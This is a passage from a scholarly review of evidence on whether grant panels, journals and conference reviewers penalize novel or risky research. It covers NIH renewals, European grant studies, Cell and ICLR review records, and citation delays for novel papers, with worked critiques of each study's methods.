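The experiments described so far used small prizes, invented scores or a single paper. Funders' records cover tens of thousands of decisions that can determine whether a laboratory survives. But nobody assigned novelty or research risk to these projects at random, and most of the available data cover only successful applicants. Researchers have had to infer how panels treat unusual work from the grants the panels renewed or from applicants' earlier publications.

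### Risk and the renewal of NIH grants

*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) covers the R01, the standard NIH grant for a scientist who runs an independent laboratory. When an R01 ends, its holder can compete for another cycle of funding. The study includes 103,164 grant cycles between 1980 and 2015, of which NIH renewed 45.2%.

Scientists don't agree on what risk is, so Azoulay and Greenblatt used four measures, all based on the papers that acknowledged the grant. "Extreme tail outcomes" is the gap between the citation percentiles of the grant's most and least cited papers, so a grant with papers at the 95th and 15th percentiles scores 80. "Disruption" is the disruption index of the grant's most disruptive paper, expressed as a percentile among all PubMed papers that year. "Pivoting" is the share of the grant's MeSH keyword pairs that were absent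 from the investigator's papers in the previous five years. "Standing out" is the share of keyword pairs that no other funded investigator under the same NIH institute and review committee used in a proposal abstract that year.

The table compares the renewal rates of grants in the lowest and highest tenths on each measure with those of the grants in between. The estimates adjust for factors including the investigator's age, citations and earlier funding, the institution's NIH funding, the year and the review committee.

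| Measure of risk | Lowest tenth (percentage points) | Highest tenth (percentage points) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme tail outcomes | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 |
| Disruption | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
| Standing out | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |

The riskiest grants, as measured by disruption, had a renewal rate about a quarter lower than the safest. The pattern held across NIH's institutes, stayed fairly stable over time and did not weaken when investigators sought a second or third renewal.

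In every row, though, more than half of the gap comes from unusually high renewal rates among the safest grants. For disruption the share is four-fifths, and the most disruptive grants were renewed more often than somewhat less disruptive ones. Panels may have been rewarding safe work more than punishing bold work. With a fixed budget the two have similar effects, since each safe grant NIH renews uses money that could have gone to a riskier one, but they may call for different instructions to reviewers.

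### The trouble with reading risk from results

A panel has to judge the risk of proposed work. Azoulay and Greenblatt instead measured risk from the papers of the funding cycle that had just ended, assuming that a risky project stays risky. Two of their measures also depend on citations from years later.

Results are a poor guide to the risk someone took. Suppose two investigators each start a project with an even chance of a breakthrough. One succeeds and publishes papers at the 99th and 40th percentiles, for a score of 59 (99 minus 40) on extreme tail outcomes. The other fails and publishes papers at the 40th and 35th, for a score of 5, despite having taken the same risk. This error probably did not create the penalty, because panels presumably like success and would have renewed the higher-scoring grant. It is more worrying that a grant can also score high because one of its papers was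 poor, since a panel that declined to renew it might have been objecting to that paper rather than to the risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt report that their findings held under several other versions of the measure, including the gap between a grant's best and median papers.

The measure also rises with the number of papers. If citation percentiles were random, two papers would be 33 points apart on average, while the most and least cited of eight would be 78 points apart. Productive grants are more likely to be renewed, so this effect should partly hide a penalty for risk. But the penalty generally shrank a little when Azoulay and Greenblatt adjusted for the number and quality of papers. They are wary of that adjustment because risk may lower the chance of renewal partly by leading to poor publications.

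Investigators who pivot to a new topic have less reason to renew the old grant and may apply for a new one instead, which the study would record as a failure to renew. Azoulay and Greenblatt could not see who applied for renewal. They point out that in 2015 NIH funded 34.5% of renewal applications, close to the 35.9% of grants in their sample that won renewal that year, so most holders probably did apply. But investigators who pivoted could be among those who did not. The researchers also checked whether panels were penalizing investigators for departing from their original proposals. Investigators who had announced a change of direction in those proposals, and then made it, faced about the same penalty as others.

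The sample also excludes applications that NIH turned down at the start and grants that produced no papers, which are the cases that matter most for false rejections. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that this makes their estimates a lower bound. If the first panel had held risky proposals to a higher standard, those it funded would be unusually strong, and the gap at renewal would understate the penalty. That argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the other biases are small, and they describe their results as correlations, not effects of risk.

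### Was the penalty too large?

Azoulay and Greenblatt tested whether panels are right to penalize risk by counting how often patents cited papers from grants that NIH had renewed. On all four measures, riskier grants led to more patent citations, though the relationship reversed for extreme tail outcomes after they adjusted for earlier productivity. They conclude that panels had held risky work to a higher standard. The reasoning is the same as in the test of borderline ICLR papers.

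But a panel may renew risky grants less often, and the renewed ones may do better, even if it holds all grants to the same standard. Suppose it renews any grant that it expects to yield at least 10 patent citations. It expects 5 to 15 citations from safe grants and 0 to 18 from risky ones, spread evenly across each range. It will renew half of the safe grants, with an average of 12.5 citations, and 44% of the risky ones, with an average of 14. A fair test would compare the citations of safe and risky grants that only just won renewal.

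Azoulay and Greenblatt also argue that a funder should tolerate more risk when a project's value is uncertain because little is known about the area or the investigator, since the experiment then teaches more. But they found that the penalty for risk was higher for new investigators on most measures. It was lower for members of the National Academy of Sciences, though few investigators were members and the estimates are imprecise. The penalty also rose with the novelty of the research when they measured risk by pivoting or standing out, but not detectably when they used extreme tail outcomes or disruption.

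### Novelty went with more renewals

Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty separately from risk, as the share of a grant's keyword pairs that had first appeared in PubMed within the preceding three years. More novel grants were renewed more often, and this advantage was about as large as the disadvantage for riskier grants. Adding novelty to the analysis hardly changed the estimates for risk. Researchers who used novelty as a stand-in for risk would have concluded that NIH panels encourage risk-taking.

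The finding comes from the February 2025 version of the paper. Azoulay and Greenblatt have since revised the abstract, which now defines risk-taking as a choice that investigators make in advance. It still reports lower renewal rates on all four measures, with a sharper penalty for new investigators and a tendency towards a sharper one for novel research. Neither abstract mentions the reward for novelty, so its absence from the new one does not suggest that the result has changed. The paper had not completed peer review by March 2026, when Azoulay's *Curriculum Vitæ* listed it as a working paper with revisions requested.

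The reward for novelty is only partly at odds with the medical-school experiment, in which the proposals that were most novel on a similar keyword measure got lower scores. Reviewers at the medical school saw only an idea, whereas an R01 panel considering a renewal sees several years of publications. The renewal decision is therefore partly ex post review, and Gross and Bergstrom's model predicts that unorthodox work is easier to accept once it has finished results. The measures also differ, and a keyword pair that first appeared three years ago may belong to a fashionable topic that many panel members already work on. Azoulay and Greenblatt got similar results when they counted only pairs from the past year, though even those may be fashionable by the time a panel meets. They also suggest that funders, who have a mandate to support new ideas, may favour projects that look innovative but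 are not very likely to fail.

Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya (2020), in *NIH funding and the pursuit of edge science*, dated the ideas that biomedical papers built on and checked which papers had NIH support. Papers that used fairly new ideas were more likely to have NIH support than papers that used old ones, but papers that used the newest ideas were less likely to have it than papers whose ideas were at least seven years old. The preference for newer ideas was mostly limited to basic science. It arose mainly because NIH funds more work in innovative areas, not because it picks the more innovative papers within an area. The preference for the most recent advances had also weakened over time. Packalen and Bhattacharya acknowledge that their data can't separate the panels' choices from the applicants', because scientists may not have asked NIH to fund their newest ideas.

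### Applicants with a record of novel work

Two European studies come closer to finding a novelty penalty, and both have data on unsuccessful applicants. They measured the novelty of the applicants' earlier publications rather than that of the proposals.

*Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2021) examined all 255 applications submitted between 2008 and 2012 to SINERGIA, a Swiss programme that funds teams of established scientists to pursue breakthroughs. Outside reviewers rated each application, and then a committee of the Swiss National Science Foundation gave it a final grade from 1 to 6. The programme funded all 80 applications graded 5 or 6, 34 of the 43 graded 4, and none of the rest.

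The study counted a scientist as novel if, in the previous three years, she had published at least one paper citing a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. The pair counted only if at least 20 other papers also cited it within five years. Applications led by a novel scientist got lower grades and were less likely to win funding, after adjustment for the applicants' publications and other characteristics. The same was true of applications with a larger share of novel scientists on the team.

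The sample is fairly small. If half of the applications had novel leaders, the standard error of a simple difference in success rates would be about 6 percentage points, so a penalty would have to be around 12 points to stand out clearly from chance. The measure is also doubtful. In the test by Bornmann and colleagues, which Ayoubi and colleagues cite as validating measures of this kind, first-time journal pairs mostly failed to match the experts' tags. Papers with first-time pairs often draw on two distant fields. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua reported in *Nature* in 2016 that interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success, which could explain some of the Swiss result without any penalty for novelty.

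A scientist whose work is novel can also submit a conventional proposal. SINERGIA reviewers judged both the project and the team, and the study can't show which one they marked down. Ayoubi and Pezzoni later wrote that they had not shown whether the panels' decisions were justified. They added that the Swiss funder had since made its requirement for novelty more explicit to applicants and reviewers.

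The study provides some evidence on Stanford's worry that scientists with radical ideas give up before anyone reviews them. It compared SINERGIA applicants with 15,121 researchers at Swiss universities who never applied, and found that novel scientists were more likely to apply. But a programme that advertises for breakthroughs might be expected to attract such people, and they may have toned down their ideas before submitting them.

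The European Commission set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to support "high-risk/high-gain" research. The second study, *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022), compared ERC applicants who had a record of highly novel papers with those who did not. Those with such a record were less likely to win a grant, even among applicants with at least one paper in the most cited 1% of their field, so weaker publications do not fully explain the penalty. Veugelers was a member of the ERC's governing Scientific Council from 2013 to 2018.

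The 2022 version treats novelty as a proxy for risk and reports a penalty for risky research. The published version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), calls the same result a penalty for novelty. The change is justified because Azoulay and Greenblatt's data show that novelty and risk can have opposite effects. The published version also reports that the penalty was larger for early-career applicants and for those whose host institution was not among the best.

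Winning an ERC grant appeared to make early-career scientists' later work more novel, partly because unsuccessful applicants cut back on highly novel research after their rejection. Suppose 10% of both groups' papers were highly novel before the competition, and afterwards the figure was 11% for winners and 8% for unsuccessful applicants. The grant would appear to add 3 percentage points, but 2 of those points would come from the decline among unsuccessful applicants. The researchers cautiously interpret this decline as a sign that applicants learned novelty is not rewarded. If they are right, a panel's rejections will also make the next round of applications less novel.

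Status also mattered in Japan, according to a 2018 study by Wang and others that Ke and colleagues summarise. The study compared projects funded through competition with projects funded from the block grants that institutions receive. Competitively funded projects were more novel on average, but only among high-status scientists. Among low-status scientists, they were less novel. Because the study compared only funded projects, this may reflect what low-status scientists were willing to propose as well as what panels chose.

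### Panels inside companies

Companies also use panels to choose research projects, and they have an interest in not missing profitable ideas. *Evaluating Novelty* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2017) studied research and development projects at a large professional-services firm. Projects of intermediate novelty received the largest share of the money they asked for. Panels were less favourable to novelty when their workloads were heavy and more favourable when their members' expertise was more varied.

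The medical-school scores had the same shape. A straight line fitted to such a curve could show a penalty, a reward or neither, depending on how many very novel projects the study included.

In a 2022 working paper, Joshua Krieger and Ramana Nanda asked whether transformational ideas were harder to fund at a global pharmaceutical firm. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite the paper, along with an experiment on a NASA robotics challenge, as evidence that evaluators emphasize feasibility. That interpretation fits Gallo and Schmaling's finding that a lack of pilot studies lowered a proposal's scores even when its novelty was held constant.

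### Do the scores predict anything?

In a 2015 paper, Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined whether panels' scores were related to what the research produced, using 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* reprints the paper with annotations. NIH converts each application's score into a percentile among the applications the same committee reviewed that year, and lower percentiles are better. The funded grants had an average percentile of 14.2, with a standard deviation of 10.2.

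Li and Agha found that a percentile score one standard deviation worse was associated with 18.6% fewer citations to the grant's papers. Because reviewers may favour famous applicants, whose papers attract citations anyway, they also compared applicants in the same field and year with similar publications, experience, earlier grants and institutions. In this comparison, the worse score was still associated with 14.8% fewer citations, as well as 7% fewer publications, 14% fewer patents and 19% fewer highly cited papers. Among funded grants, then, panels predicted highly cited papers at least as well as ordinary output, which is some evidence against the claim that they cannot recognize important work.

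*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) disputed the practical value of this result. It reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, on the grounds that falling success rates had left only applications in this range with a serious chance of funding. Within that range, it found that the scores distinguished poorly between more and less productive grants.

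Both findings can be correct, because a difference that is easy to detect across 137,215 grants can be too small to help much in choosing between two of them. The average grant in Li and Agha's data received 291 citations, so a 14.8% difference is about 43 citations, far less than the standard deviation of 574. If citations roughly follow a log-normal distribution with the reported mean and median (116), the better-scored of two grants ten percentile points apart would receive more citations only about 53% of the time.

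Restricting the sample to funded grants also weakens any correlation between scores and citations. Percentile scores are spread evenly over all applications, so their standard deviation is about 29. Among funded grants it is 10.2, and it would be about 6 if the scores were spread evenly between 0 and 20. If each point of the score were worth the same throughout, the correlation with citations would be nearly three times as strong among all applications as among funded ones. The reanalysis therefore shows that panels have trouble ranking good applications, which agrees with the evidence that reviewers disagree most about the strongest ones. It doesn't show that panels can't tell good applications from bad. Li and Agha's curve is steepest at the best scores, however, so scores may be more informative there than the reanalysis suggests.

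About 1% of the funded grants had percentile scores worse than 50 and got their money because NIH staff made an exception. In this group, grants with worse scores tended to receive more citations. The staff seem to have had some skill in picking neglected applications, though they chose very few from a very large pool.

These results don't rule out a novelty penalty, because a panel could rank applications well overall and still take a point off every novel one. To detect that, a study would have to check whether novel grants later do better than conventional grants with the same score, but Li and Agha did not separate the two kinds of grants. They also deliberately left out rejected applications, because a rejected project might have produced less due to a lack of money.

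### Which studies find a penalty?

| Study | What it classified | Novelty | Research risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azoulay and Greenblatt | Papers from funded NIH grants | Higher renewal | Lower renewal |
| Packalen and Bhattacharya | Ideas in published papers | More NIH support, except for the newest ideas | Not measured |
| Ayoubi and colleagues | Applicants' earlier papers | Lower grades, less funding | Not measured |
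| Veugelers and colleagues | Applicants' earlier papers | Less funding | Not measured separately |
| Criscuolo and colleagues | Company projects | Most funding at intermediate levels | Not measured |
| Li and Agha | Scores of funded NIH grants | Not measured | Not measured |

Two studies classified applicants by their earlier papers, and both found a plain novelty penalty. The studies that looked at the work itself found a reward or mixed results. Panels may distrust people with unusual records more than they distrust unusual projects. But the difference could equally arise because the first two studies covered European funders, measured novelty with journal pairs instead of keywords, or were the only ones to include rejected applicants. Nobody has applied both kinds of measure to the same competition. Only one large study examines research risk, and its measures rely on hindsight.

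The records are more consistent about who is disadvantaged. Early-career applicants faced a larger novelty penalty at the ERC, and new investigators faced a larger risk penalty at NIH. In Japan, competitively funded work was more novel only among high-status scientists. A panel that uses an applicant's reputation to decide which unusual ideas to trust would produce this pattern, whether or not that trust is justified.

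## Records of journal and conference decisions

Two of the funding studies found that applicants with a record of novel work were less likely to win grants, but the largest study of journal decisions found a preference for novel manuscripts. Other records from journals and conferences show how well editors spot important papers, how long unusual papers take to get through review, and what reviewers mean when they call a paper novel.

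### A preference for novelty at 49 journals

For *Is novel research worth doing?* (2022), Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues obtained the review files of 20,538 manuscripts submitted to the life-science journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* between 2013 and 2018, and of 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals in 2018. Following Uzzi and colleagues, they measured novelty by the most atypical journal pairs in a manuscript's references and conventionality by the median pair. A manuscript can score high on both if most of its journal pairs are common and a few are unusual.

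The journals accepted 32% of the manuscripts in the sample. The acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth (95% interval 3.3 to 8.6), after adjustment for conventionality and other features. The most conventional fifth had a 19.9-point advantage over the least conventional, although *Cell* favoured less conventional manuscripts.

The 5.9-point advantage for novel manuscripts depends on what Teplitskiy and colleagues held constant. Manuscripts with atypical journal pairs tend to cite a wider range of journals (correlation 0.50), and each additional standard deviation of range was associated with a 4.6-point lower acceptance rate. The most and least novel fifths are about 2.8 standard deviations apart in novelty, so they should differ by about 1.4 standard deviations in range. That would lower the novel manuscripts' acceptance rate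 by 1.4 × 4.6 = 6.4 points, enough to cancel their advantage. The researchers had a good reason to adjust for range, because citing many journals automatically produces atypical pairs. But their result applies to manuscripts that cite an equally wide range of journals and are equally conventional overall, so it doesn't show that the average highly novel manuscript did better than the average conventional one.

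### Editors liked novelty more than reviewers did

The table compares the most novel fifth of manuscripts with the least novel fifth at each stage, in percentage points.

| Decision | All journals with data | Largest difference in one group |
|---|---|---|
| Editor sends the manuscript to reviewers | +5.6 | +14.5 (*Cell*) |
| Reviewer recommends acceptance or revision | No clear difference | +5.8 (physics) |
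| Editor accepts after review, at equal reviewer enthusiasm | +7.0 | +18.1 (*Cell*) |

Reviewers were close to neutral, and most of the preference came from editors. At a selective journal like *Cell*, a premium of 18.1 points at least doubles a manuscript's chance of acceptance.

The last row may overstate the editors' own preference for novelty. The measure of reviewers' enthusiasm puts requests for major revisions in the same category as recommendations to accept. If novel manuscripts got more favourable reports within that category, editors who simply followed the reports would seem to favour novelty. The finding that reviewers disagreed no more about novel manuscripts has the same weakness, because a reviewer who wants to accept and one who wants major revisions are counted as agreeing.

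Teplitskiy and colleagues also looked for signs that novel manuscripts were worse. Novel manuscripts received more citations in their first year. In a smaller group with five years of data, they received fewer, but that result changed with the choice of controls.

### What the review files leave out

The researchers could calculate novelty only for manuscripts that they found in print, so the sample lacks about half of *Cell*'s rejections and includes only 6,785 of the 44,350 physics submissions. The missing manuscripts could make a journal appear to prefer novel work when it does not. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 novel and 1,000 conventional manuscripts and accepts 20% of each. If researchers can trace 60% of the rejected conventional manuscripts but only 40% of the rejected novel ones, they will calculate acceptance rates of 29% for conventional manuscripts (200 of 680) and 38% for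 novel ones (200 of 520).

Teplitskiy and colleagues think a serious distortion is unlikely. For some *Cell* manuscripts they had the originally submitted version, and its novelty also predicted acceptance. But this evidence comes only from *Cell*, the journal with the strongest preference for novelty.

Review files leave out research that scientists never did or never submitted. A scientist with a strange and shaky result may not submit it to *Cell*, in which case the novel manuscripts *Cell* receives are better than novel work in general. It is also hard to tell from reference lists whether a paper's claims contradict accepted views, so the 49 journals may welcome unusual combinations of fields and still resist dissent within a field.

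### How good editors miss the most cited papers

Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*. The three journals rejected 946, and other journals later published 757 of those, according to *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014).

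Judged by later citations, the journals mostly chose well. Papers with better reviews later got more citations, even among those rejected. Desk-rejected papers, which editors turned down without sending to reviewers, got fewer citations than papers rejected after review. But the journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them at the desk.

A journal can choose well and still reject most of the future stars, because it rejects many more papers than it accepts. If 4.5% of the 62 accepted papers and 1.5% of the 757 rejected ones become stars, an accepted paper is three times as likely to become one, but about 11 of the roughly 14 stars are among the rejected papers.

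The journals accepted none of the top 14, which could be bad luck. Statsguy's *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?* points out that if each of the 14 had the same 6.2% chance of acceptance as any other manuscript, the journals would reject them all about 40% of the time. The data therefore don't show a bias against exceptional papers. But this is a weak defence of the journals, since it assumes that they cannot recognize an exceptional paper at all. If each had a 20% chance, the journals would reject them all only about 4% of the time.

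The study did not measure novelty, although people often cite it as evidence that journals resist unconventional work. Papers can attract citations for many reasons besides novelty. In *Peer review and gatekeeping*, Bloom (2014), the *BMJ*'s executive editor, also objects to blaming peer review for decisions that editors made alone. She says that the *BMJ*'s research editors look for breadth of interest and potential impact on clinical practice, and do not try to predict citations. All 14 papers appeared in other journals, so rejection only delayed their publication.

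Journals in other fields have similar records. Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, surveyed authors about the history of 10,580 published manuscripts, most of them in ecology. Papers that later reached the top tenth of their journal by citations were 23% as likely as ordinary papers to have been desk-rejected and 41% as likely to have been rejected after review. Only 3.8% of rejected manuscripts went on to be cited more than the median paper in the journal that had rejected them.

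The 3.8% figure makes the journals' decisions look better than they were. Authors sent 78% of rejected manuscripts to journals with a lower impact factor (the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles). Papers in less prominent journals tend to attract fewer citations whatever their quality. Compared with other papers in their new journals, 9.2% of the rejected manuscripts reached the top tenth, close to the 10% expected for papers there overall. The survey also did not cover manuscripts that were never published.

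Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes a study of economics journals in which Card and DellaVigna found that papers with better reviews were more likely to be among the most cited 2%. As at the medical journals, better reviews predicted more citations even among rejected papers. Reviewers can evidently recognize important work to some extent, but none of these three studies compared novel papers with conventional ones.

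### Slower decisions on disruptive papers

Novel papers may also take longer to review. *Bias against scientific novelty* (Liang, Mao and Li, 2023) examines the time from submission to acceptance for 778,345 articles in 1,159 journals. A summary of the work, *Higher Novelty, Longer Handling Process?*, estimates that this time rises from 100 to 137 days as a paper's disruption index rises from −0.1 to 0.1.

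Liang and colleagues call the index a measure of novelty, but it depends on citations made after review. Reviewers must therefore have been responding to something else, such as a claim that needed more checking. Part of the delay may come from authors, who can take months to revise a paper. Even if reviewers caused the whole delay, extra checking is a reasonable response to a claim with a low base rate. The sample contains only accepted papers, so it can't show whether journals rejected disruptive work more often.

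Well-known authors got their papers accepted faster, but this advantage was smaller for more disruptive papers. Liang and colleagues suggest that when a paper challenges accepted views, reviewers rely less on the author's name and look harder at the content. In the grant studies, by contrast, newcomers seemed to face a larger penalty for novelty or risk-taking. Reputation may matter more there because grant panels have less content to look at.

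### What conference reviewers mean by novelty

The machine learning conference ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, so researchers can see what reviewers call novel. In 2022 and 2023, ICLR asked reviewers to rate each paper's technical and empirical novelty. From the papers on which reviewers largely agreed, *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) took the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated on each scale. Ratings matched decisions, with high-rated papers accepted and low-rated papers rejected, for 93.5% of papers on technical novelty and 97.0% on empirical novelty.

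This close match does not mean that novelty gets papers accepted. The sample leaves out the middling and disputed papers, for which the match would be weaker. ICLR's form also asked about "novelty and significance" together, so a reviewer who found a paper new but unimportant might have given it a low rating. The benchmark offers further evidence that the ratings reflect general quality. Some automatic measures of novelty seemed to agree with the reviewers, but among accepted papers alone, no measure correlated with the ratings above 0.15. A reviewer who calls a paper "not novel enough" may partly mean that it isn't good enough.

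Reviewers also find novelty in different parts of a paper. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) gives examples from ICLR 2026. One reviewer praised a paper for defining a new research problem, another for applying a constraint the reviewer had never seen in that type of model, and a third for using historical archives, which are rare at the conference. A reviewer also criticized a method for making the same basic change as an existing one. A reference list might reveal the use of archives, but probably not the new problem or the method's similarity to an existing one.

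*Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) examined reviews of 182 ICLR 2025 papers, chosen because their reviewers had discussed novelty at length. Reviewers often checked the authors' claims against earlier work themselves. Some judged each contribution separately, while others gave a single verdict on the whole paper. One researcher identified these patterns by reading the reviews. Typical reviews may be less careful than those in this sample.

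### How authors and reviewers differ

In *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, Yang and Zhang (2026) compared authors and reviewers using 15,328 *Nature Communications* papers with published reviews. Authors promoted new results in the introductions of 87% of papers, new theory in 38% and new methods in 30%. Of the reviewers' comments on a specific kind of novelty, 50% were about results, 22% about theory and 28% about methods.

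These figures exaggerate the gap, because a paper can make several kinds of claim but each reviewer comment counts toward only one. The authors' figures become 56% for results, 24% for theory and 19% for methods when calculated as shares of all the kinds of claim they made. The main difference is that reviewers pay more attention to methods than authors do.

Yang and Zhang also measured how much authors used promotional words such as "unique" and "revolutionary". Among papers with highly atypical references, those with more promotional language received more favourable comments on novelty. Among moderately novel papers, reviewers disagreed more when the language was more promotional. Authors may therefore affect how novel their work seems, though those with better results may also feel freer to boast. The sample includes only papers that the journal published, so it can't show whether promotion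 helps a paper get accepted.

*What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) examined 28,358 accepted and rejected ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. Disagreements among reviewers were associated with rejection for papers with high average scores and with acceptance for papers with low ones, which suggests that one strong critic could block a paper and one strong supporter could sometimes rescue one. Low-scoring and borderline papers also did better when their authors answered reviewers quickly and at length. Replying lets an author with an unfamiliar idea correct a misunderstanding, which the reviewers at the medical school gave applicants no chance to do. But authors with stronger papers may also find it easier to answer criticism, and the study did not test whether replies helped novel papers more than others.

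### Why journals and funders might differ

One explanation is that journals judge finished results, while funders judge proposed work. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, unbiased reviewers can reject an unorthodox proposal and later welcome the same project's results. Teplitskiy and colleagues find this explanation compelling. In *Journal editors, reviewers don’t show bias against novelty* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2022), Teplitskiy says novel ideas may still be at a disadvantage at earlier, more uncertain stages.

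The difference in timing explains why journals might not penalize novelty, but it explains less well why they would prefer it. If finished results were enough to make scientists favour novel work, reviewers should have preferred it as clearly as editors did.

Editors also like novelty because they want people to read and cite their journal, whereas a grant panel gains much less from publicity. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that editors of top journals may favour novelty to stand out from competitors, or that *Cell*'s editors may have more time and expertise to evaluate unusual work. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* reports that studies with more surprising findings appeared in journals with slightly higher impact factors. It suggests that such journals accept weaker evidence in exchange for apparent novelty.

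The evidence on impact factors conflicts, however. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) found that novel papers appeared in journals with lower impact factors. They counted pairs of journals cited together for the first time, while Teplitskiy and colleagues measured how atypical the pairs were, so journals may accept unusual combinations more readily than completely new ones. Researchers may also choose to submit very novel papers to less prominent journals.

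Self-selection could lead grant panels to penalize novelty more than journals do, even if both applied the same standards. Suppose scientists propose 100 novel and 100 conventional projects, and 30 of the novel ones and 80 of the conventional ones would succeed. A panel that knows these odds will give the novel proposals lower scores. If scientists write up only the successes, a journal would have no reason to mark down the novel projects it receives.

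Funders' decisions also affect what journals receive. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite an estimate that scientists abandon between a third and a half of the projects that funders reject. If funders hold novel proposals to a higher standard, the novel projects that survive will be better than average, and journals that judge only on quality will accept them more often. The funders' penalty could then partly explain the journals' preference for novelty. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same projects from proposal to publication and measure novelty the same way at both stages.

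## Citation records and delayed recognition

Citations record how quickly researchers start using a paper after a journal publishes it. If novel papers attract few citations at first and many later, researchers in the field were slow to see their value, and reviewers from that field may have been slow too. But citation records cover only papers that at least one journal has accepted.

### Novel papers start slowly

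Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, followed 661,643 articles from 2001 for 15 years. They measured novelty by whether a paper cited pairs of journals that had not been cited together before, and about 89% of papers had no new pair. They classed a paper as highly novel if its novelty score was in the top 1% of its field, and as moderately novel if it had a new pair but a lower score.

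One highly novel paper identified how valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, acts on cells. It cited 42 journals, which form 861 pairs, 9 of them new. Most of the new pairs linked a journal on gene expression to journals in fields such as psychiatry and pharmacology.

Highly novel papers had more varied citation outcomes than papers with no new pair. Their odds of being in the most cited tenth of their field, rather than the middle 80%, were 18% higher, and their odds of being in the least cited tenth were 15% higher. The table gives the odds of reaching the top 1% relative to papers with no new pair. All these estimates adjust for field, number of authors, international collaboration and number of references.

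| Calendar years of citations, including the year of publication | Highly novel | Moderately novel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −27% | −24% |
| 2 | −25% | −19% |
| 3 | −3%* | −10% |
| 4 | +15% | −7% |
| 10 | +43% | +9% |
| 15 | +57% | +13% |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Even the final advantage is modest in absolute terms. Raising the odds by 57% increases a 1% chance to about 1.6%, so the vast majority of highly novel papers never became top papers. The delay was also short, since highly novel papers had caught up by the third calendar year. This delay could still hurt a researcher whose employer counts two years of citations, but it was much shorter than the decades Polanyi waited.

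Individual papers can take longer to gain recognition. In a 2016 working paper, Wang and colleagues give the example of a 2004 *PLOS Biology* paper in which Denk and Horstmann described a method that lets researchers trace connections between neurons. A blade inside an electron microscope shaves thin slices off a block of tissue, and the microscope photographs each fresh surface. The paper did not reach the top 1% in biology by citations until 2012.

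Wang and colleagues argue that differences in quality can't easily explain why novel papers were cited less than others at first and more later, since higher quality should have favored the same papers throughout. At least two other explanations remain. Scientists may resist approaches that threaten their own, or they may need time to learn how to use an unfamiliar idea. Citation counts alone can't distinguish between these two.

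The slow start may also depend on how researchers measure novelty. At the 49 journals, manuscripts with atypical journal pairs received more citations in their first year. The prestige of those journals probably doesn't explain the difference, because Wang and colleagues found a delay even among papers in high-impact journals.

### Readers in other fields

The long-run advantage of highly novel papers came from citations in other fields. Their odds of ranking in the top 1% by such citations were 95% higher than for papers with no new pair. When ranked by citations from their own field, they were behind for seven years and never gained a measurable advantage.

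This is probably due in part to how Wang and colleagues measured novelty. About 96% of the new pairs were of journals that shared no subject category, so a highly novel paper usually draws on several fields and is likely to interest readers in all of them.

The finding still matters for peer review because it shows how reviewers could penalize novelty even if they correctly judge a paper's value to their own field. Suppose a novel paper will receive 10 citations from its home field and 90 from elsewhere, while a conventional paper will receive 40 from its home field and 10 from elsewhere. Reviewers who consider only what their own colleagues will use should prefer the conventional paper, although the novel one will receive twice as many total citations. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against drawing reviewers from a single discipline.

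Highly novel papers appeared in journals with impact factors about 17% lower than those of journals that published comparable papers with equally long reference lists. Before adjustment, however, novel papers appeared in journals with higher impact factors on average.

### Familiar papers with a few unusual combinations

*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi and colleagues, 2013) examines a milder form of novelty in 17.9 million papers. The researchers used each paper's median journal pair to sort the papers into a more conventional half and a less conventional half. They classified a paper as having atypical combinations if its tenth-percentile pair was rarer than chance would predict, and about 41% met this criterion. A "hit" was a paper in the most cited 5% after eight years. The table gives the share of hits among papers from 1990 to 2000.

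| | Without atypical combinations | With atypical combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Less conventional overall | 2.05% | 5.33% |
| More conventional overall | 5.82% | 9.11% |

Uzzi and colleagues conclude that the most influential science adds a few unusual combinations to a largely conventional base. However, having both features doesn't seem to bring any benefit beyond the sum of their separate effects. Atypical combinations add about 3.3 percentage points to the share of highly cited papers whether conventionality is high or low, and high conventionality adds about 3.8 points with or without atypical combinations.

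Authors can affect how conventional their work looks. Uzzi and colleagues mention that Newton presented his laws of gravitation with accepted geometry, although he had used his new calculus to develop them. Judged by its reference list, such a paper would look more conventional than the thinking behind it.

### Newer evidence on which kinds of novelty pay

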